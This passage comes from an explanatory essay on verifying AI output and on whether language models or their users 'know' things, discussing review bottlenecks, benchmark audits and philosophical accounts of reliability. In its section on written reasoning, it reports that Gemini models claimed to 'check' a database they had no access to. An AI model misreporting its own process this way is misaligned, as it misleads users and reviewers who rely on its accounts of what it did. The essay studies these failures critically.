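| Share prices | 3.0% | 3.3 times |
| Basketball scores | 17.2% | 2.3 times |
| Lottery numbers | 40.2% | 1.4 times |

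If the two checkers in the first example shared mistakes to this extent, the second one would raise the share of right outputs from 92 per cent to between 94 and 97 per cent, not 98. This is a rough illustration, because shared mistakes depend on the questions and on how accurate each model is. The models' mistakes may overlap because both do worse on older events, just as separately written programs fail together on hard inputs, rather than because they learned the same falsehoods.

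### Human review

People can check things that no test covers, such as whether a question was worth answering, but they also miss faults. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems in 2024 to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions, but the 500 that remained still included at least 82 bad ones. The engineers who found these in 2026 had the advantage of knowing which problems o3 had failed. Experts who have seen the original fix may also overlook a detail missing from the description because they already know what the programmer did.

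In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. This helps keep the two checks independent, because a reviewer who sees the analysis first may just agree with it.

Models can produce work much faster than people can carefully review it. Suppose a programmer can properly review 10 changes a day. If 70 per cent of them are right and the programmer misses 20 per cent of the wrong ones, 0.6 bad changes a day get into the software. Now suppose an agent produces 40 changes a day, and the programmer rushes to review them all and misses 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The number of bad changes rises to 7.2 a day, twelve times as many, even though 70 per cent of the agent's changes are still right. The programmer could keep the old standard by leaving 30 changes a day unreviewed and unused, but that would waste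 most of the extra speed.

Mathematicians have the same problem. OpenAI says an average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If one expert spent a week checking the manuscripts on each of the 372 problems, checking them all would take about seven years. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

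More reviewers would not fully solve this, because some of the writing is hard to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. In late October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, another famous problem, but withheld all 1,147 pages while five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

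### What a model writes about its reasoning

A reviewer can't reliably save time by reading a model's chain of thought, because it may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. The model writes it token by token, like any other text. Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini models often claimed to "check" a database before judging a statement, but as far as the researchers could tell, the models had no web search and so had no database to check.

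Written reasoning is still useful. It sometimes reveals something important, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the release notes. A reader can also check whether the argument is valid, and a valid argument from true premises supports its conclusion however the model arrived at it. Checking the argument doesn't verify claims about what the model did. The record of a model's searches, for example, is much better evidence that it looked up a dose than its own account.

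### Which work is easy to check

Checks are easy and trustworthy when someone can state in advance exactly what a right answer must satisfy. A computer can multiply two factors, confirm that a puzzle move is legal, compare a copied dose with the original record, or check a Lean proof of a theorem whose statement people have read and understood. A model that is often wrong can still be very useful for such work if its failed attempts don't take too much time or money.

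Ordinary software is harder to check, because the tests cover only some cases and may not match what the user wants. Factual answers are easy to check if there is a trusted source, though someone has to open the cited page and see whether it supports the answer. Forecasts are simple to score, but only after the event, so a company deciding today whether to buy oil has to rely on the forecaster's past record.

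Many tasks can be divided so that people check only the parts that machines can't. A hospital's computer can compare a model's answer with the drug reference and correct the units, leaving a pharmacist to decide whether the usual dose limit suits the patient. The best check on that decision may be another expert's opinion. The outcome proves little, because a patient may recover or get worse for reasons other than the dose.

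Open-ended research is even harder to check, because nobody sees the results of experiments a researcher decided not to run. For example, one agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too early, and running the agents' programs would not have revealed this.

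## Whether a usually correct model knows, and whether its users do

Suppose a nurse asks a model for a drug's dose limit. The model is right about doses 99 times in 100, and the nurse believes its answer of 4 grams without checking a drug reference, and so depends on the model alone. We can ask whether the model knows the limit and whether the nurse now knows it. The answers may differ, as they seem to for Lackey's creationist teacher and her pupils.

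### Five definitions and a platypus

Researchers often say that a model "knows" a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this usage with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would require of a model. It illustrates some of the definitions with the small model Llama 3 8B and the fact that platypuses are mammals.

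| What knowledge is | What a model would need | Does Llama 3 8B know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits the rest of one's beliefs | High confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | No |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, and either sound reasoning or a source in the training data | Yes |
| True belief that leads to other correct predictions | Probable confidence in the fact and in relevant facts that follow from it | Yes |
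| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | High confidence that comes only from aiming at the truth | No accepted test |
| A basic state, which we can't analyse as belief plus something else | The fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No useful test |

Llama's answers included that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues count the last two as a contradiction. When they asked for a step-by-step explanation, Llama generated one that described what mammals have in common and explained that the platypus is an unusual mammal. That was enough for justified true belief. Llama also passed the test based on predictions, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always true.

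The requirement that all beliefs fit together seems too strict. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a generalisation with exceptions, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The test for justification may be too easy, because a model can write a good explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. Goldman judged Nelson's mathematical belief unjustified because of how Nelson had reached it. Goldman's own theory, which isn't among the five, would require a belief and a high truth-ratio over a stated range of questions.

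Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists. Both groups liked the definition based on intellectual virtue, with 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists agreeing. They differed over true belief, which 52 per cent of computer scientists accepted as a definition and 49 per cent of philosophers rejected. The survey left out the requirement that beliefs fit together, which may have put some philosophers off. The groups also differed about models:

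| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The survey included so few computer scientists that the difference between 34 and 31 per cent is about one person. The answers date from 2024, and most of the philosophers knew less about language models than the computer scientists did. The survey is better evidence of specialists' disagreement about what knowledge is than of what models can do.

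### Whether a model believes anything

Four of the five definitions require the model to believe the fact, and Fierro and colleagues treat belief as high confidence. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, thinks belief requires more than confidence. On his account, believing something means committing oneself to its truth despite being uncertain, and he finds it hard to attribute either the commitment or the uncertainty to a model.

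Broersen still credits models with knowledge in a practical sense, much as we say that a book contains knowledge although it has no beliefs. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can reasonably describe a system as having beliefs and aims when this helps us understand what it does. Broersen also points out that if the facts had been different, the model's answers would have been too. This resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition, but it holds only for facts that people have written about accurately and often enough. For example, the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai didn't depend on when he was born.

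There is some evidence that models have belief-like states. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe detected signs of the Volvo B58's true maker in Gemma. But beliefs normally guide what people say, and Gemma usually answers "BMW", so it is hard to say which maker it believes is right. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained are just as puzzling. They accepted both the old answer and the new one, and we would probably say that a person who did this hadn't made up their mind.

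Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, denies that models have any beliefs. He argues that a believer must think, reason and understand, and that a model only imitates people who do. People form beliefs in response to the world, whereas a model learns from what people have written about it.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but many models now also learn from checks on whether their code runs or their mathematics is right. A model with a search tool can also read a current drug reference. These additions don't show that models understand anything, but they make it harder to infer what models lack from the fact that they learned by predicting text.

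### The "bullshit" view

Some philosophers call the output of language models bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it impresses or persuades. Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*. VentureBeat's *Why AI is a know-it-all know-nothing* quotes their claim that developers design models to produce plausible text "without any actual concern for truth". Landes (2025) adds in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that "hallucination" misleadingly suggests a malfunction, when the model is choosing likely words just as it does when it is right.

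Pritchard thinks the comparison is apt but not literally correct. Bullshitters have motives, such as wanting to look clever, that matter more to them than the truth. In his view, a model has no motives, so it can't be indifferent to the truth.

People rely on thermometers, which have no motives, so a lack of concern for the truth is a reason for distrust only if it makes false answers more likely or harder to foresee. Developers can also partly make up for a model's lack of concern by penalising wrong answers in training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor at almost the same accuracy. "Bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense would describe both models equally well, so the term doesn't help users choose between chatbots, though it may discourage them from treating one as an honest person.

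### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

The nurse might still learn the paracetamol limit from the model even if the model knows nothing. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that trusting the model isn't enough, because reflective knowledge requires people to understand the grounds for a claim or, failing that, to keep assessing how reliable their source is. He accepts that a model can pass on information reliably, but worries that people who get used to correct answers will stop trying to understand them. That is a reasonable concern about education, but Goldman's reply to internalists, that young children can't assess their sources either, still applies.

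Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, takes Goldman's side and applies his theory to computers. On this view, which he calls computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to be able to follow the calculation. People judge the algorithm's reliability by three kinds of indicator:

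- Technical performance includes error rates, validation against real data and the record of similar methods.
- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm implements the relevant concepts and theories, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
- Social scrutiny includes debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the people affected.

Durán compares this to trusting a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, it has shown what it should, and other trained people can confirm or dispute what someone sees through it.

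Durán does not think high accuracy in one test makes a model reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. Its discrimination was about 95 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Durán still considers it unreliable because it used only facial features and had no connection to any theory of why people commit crimes.

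This is consistent with Durán's definition, even though the network's outputs were mostly right. He takes reliability to be an algorithm's tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not only its past successes, and he doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. Reliability can also vary from place to place. He reports that IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but that only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

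On this account, the nurse's belief could be justified even if she has never heard of the tests her hospital ran on the model. But it is hard to decide how much testing is enough. Durán acknowledges that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh the indicators against one another, so two hospitals could disagree about the same evidence.

### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that counting successes isn't enough to judge reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) explains the objection with a program that identifies suspects from photographs. Suppose the program has an excellent record and then identifies an innocent person as a criminal. The error barely changes its truth-ratio, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough for us to stop calling the program reliable.

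The guidance software on the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, included parts that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the first flight, the software converted a number to a format too small to hold it, and the rocket was soon lost. That one failure, after a long run of successes, showed that nobody should have relied on the software in the new rocket.

Durán replies that people need not give up on an algorithm after every serious error. What they should do depends on the cause:

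- The error may have been bad luck. If it doesn't recur when someone runs the program again under the same conditions, they can keep their opinion of the program. If it does recur, it is probably systematic.
- The conditions may have changed, as when a face-recognition program meets people in surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
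- People may have trusted the program for a bad reason, such as the accuracy of the criminal-faces network. They should replace that reason if a better one becomes available.
- A relevant check may have been missing. A program called NarxCare flagged a patient, Kathryn, as a likely drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Doctors who compared its output with her medical history could have corrected it.

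The advice about bad luck works poorly for language models. Suppose a model says 6 grams in one run out of 100. A second run would almost certainly give the right limit, so the error would count as bad luck under Durán's test. But one nurse in 100 would still get the wrong answer. The other three replies are good advice for people who maintain a system, but less useful to someone who has just received an answer and has no sign that anything is wrong. Durán expects that his conditions won't cover every case.

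Humphreys's objection combines two concerns. The first is that some errors do more harm than others. A hospital can allow for this by setting a higher penalty for wrong answers, without changing its estimate of how often they occur. The second is that a single strange error can show how a system works. Durán mentions an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on snow in the background. If it labels even one husky in the snow as a wolf, there is good reason to doubt its earlier successes too. Durán's reply does not refute this second concern, which is close to Pritchard's argument.

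### Pritchard's parachute

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in the journal *Synthese* in August, accepts that generative AI is usually right and still denies that trusting it gives people knowledge. His argument has five steps:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on something only if it could not easily fail.
3. Something that nearly always succeeds may still be able to fail easily.
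4. Generative AI is usually right, but its answers could easily have been false.
5. It is therefore untrustworthy. Since knowledge also requires epistemic safety, someone whose only reason for a belief is that the AI gave it as an answer doesn't know it, even if it is true.

To support the third step, he imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but he thinks nobody should trust it. He uses the lottery ticket to make the same point about beliefs.

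Pritchard bases the fourth step on model hallucinations. He argues that a model gives true answers by default because it imitates knowledgeable people, but that nothing in it rules out a false one. He adds that AI systems can describe one picture correctly and fail on another that people can't distinguish from it. He cites a 2019 study, which predates today's chatbots, but a chatbot that changes its answer when a user rewords a question has a similar weakness.

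He does not conclude that people should avoid AI. Someone who uses it and also has independent support for the answer can gain knowledge.

### Do frequency and "could easily fail" stay apart?

The parachute example is less convincing than it seems. A parachute with a 1 per cent chance of failing on each jump is terrible by purely statistical standards, because a person who made 100 jumps with it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99^100). Pritchard says parachutists carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute often fails. But if the reserve had the same failure rate and failed independently, it would cut the chance of both failing to one in 10,000, which is reason enough to carry it.

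Suppose there are two better parachutes, the Feather and the Anvil. The Feather fails once in a million jumps, but on every jump a tiny difference in tension would have broken a delicate part. The Anvil fails once in 10,000 jumps, but only when several inspectors have all missed the same fault. On Pritchard's account the Anvil is more trustworthy because it could not easily fail, but hardly anyone would choose a parachute that fails 100 times as often. His second step therefore looks wrong as a general rule about what to rely on, though it is more plausible as a condition on knowledge, as the lottery ticket example suggests.

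Near misses matter in practice because they often turn into failures when conditions change. A car that barely starts all summer probably won't start in a frost. If the tests include winter, this weakness appears in the failure rate. Pritchard notes that, according to Orestis Palermos and others, some definitions of reliability that aren't purely statistical can guarantee that a success could not easily have been a failure. Durán's definition comes close to this, since it covers an appropriate range of cases and not just past ones. Tests of language models should therefore include reworded and untidy questions too.

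A low failure rate can't turn the belief that a lottery ticket will lose into knowledge, however many tests people run, so reliability and knowledge are different. For someone deciding whether to act on an answer, the failure rate over realistic questions usually matters more than whether the answer counts as knowledge.

### Which answers could easily have been false?

Pritchard assesses generative AI as a single source, but the AI's errors aren't spread evenly. If a model is always wrong about the same ten drugs and always right about 90 others, however people word the question, its answers about the 90 could not easily have been false. In the same way, Henry knows a barn when he sees one in an ordinary district, even though barn façades would fool him elsewhere.

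Real models fall between this and random error. They do worst on facts that few documents mention, and seldom get the capitals of countries wrong. So someone who asks for the capital of France and trusts the answer probably gains knowledge. Pritchard could reply that this person's method is to believe every answer the model gives, which would often lead to false beliefs on obscure subjects. But if we describe methods that broadly, eyesight doesn't give knowledge either, because people often misjudge distant things. This is the generality problem again, and Pritchard's conclusion about all of generative AI depends on describing methods very broadly.

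However, these boundaries are hard for users to see. The model's tone can stay the same when a person goes from asking about a well-known drug to asking about a rare one, so they may not notice that a correct answer is now a matter of luck rather than knowledge.

### Whether human experts pass the same test

Pritchard accepts that experts get confused and sometimes lie, but he thinks hallucinations are a different kind of error, because a confused expert is at least trying to be accurate and a liar is trying to hide something. *New sources of inaccuracy* also treats hallucinations as technically and conceptually different from human misinformation.

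Experts and chatbots may well be different, but Pritchard's test is how easily an answer could have been false, and trying to be accurate isn't enough to pass it. Researchers were presumably trying to be accurate in the SCORE papers, yet only about half of those papers replicated. A reader who simply believed one of them could easily have been wrong. If trusting a chatbot never yields knowledge, neither does trusting a good deal of published science. Pritchard might accept this, but his argument would then be about weak sources in general, and some AI answers would be stronger than some expert ones. A fair comparison would put the same questions to experts and models, reword them slightly, and count how often each went wrong.

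### What it means when a model admits a mistake

Pritchard also says that a model usually takes back a false statement as soon as a user points out the error. He sees this as a sign that the model was neither confused nor lying, but lacked any concern for the truth. He gives no measurements of how often this happens. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues noted that chatbots could admit mistakes when pressed, but they were describing ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, which is too old to be good evidence about current models.

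Even if current models readily admit errors, this wouldn't support his conclusion without testing whether they also retract correct answers when users challenge them. If a model takes back right and wrong answers equally often, it is giving in to the user, and we can't learn from its admissions whether it could recognise the error. If it mostly takes back wrong ones, it can partly tell true from false, which counts against the idea that it has no connection to the truth. GPT 5.4 showed some of this ability when it rejected false basketball scores more often than it could state the right ones. Readily admitting errors is also compatible with a connection to the truth, as when an honest doctor withdraws a wrong dose after a colleague points to the chart.

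### Who has to do the checking

Pritchard's advice to check is sound even if parts of his argument fail, but users may not see the need to check. Heersmink and colleagues argue that people should trust a chatbot only as far as it is trustworthy, and that its fluent, humanlike conversation makes this difficult. In March 2023 one of these researchers asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google Search gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such confident, plausible but inaccurate output "careless speech". Craig's good informant has some recognisable feature that goes with being right, and a confident tone can't be that feature if wrong answers have it too.

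Landes calls models bullshitters but thinks people can learn from them about anything within "epistemic reach", meaning anything those people could find out for themselves with enough effort. He imagines standing bored in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks and inventing a clever remark about the village in the background. If his friend looks at the village and sees that the remark is right, the friend has learned something, even though Landes made it up. Similarly, a programmer can check a model's code by running it, and a reader can check its argument by thinking it through.

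The nurse can't find out the paracetamol limit by looking at the patient, so she needs another source, but she may not have to consult it herself. People who read the lottery result in a newspaper don't check it either, because they can rely on the newspaper's care. A hospital could take similar care by blocking any limit the model gives that differs from the current drug reference. A false limit then couldn't easily reach the nurse, and she could know the usual limit by trusting the hospital's system, even if she couldn't by trusting the model alone.
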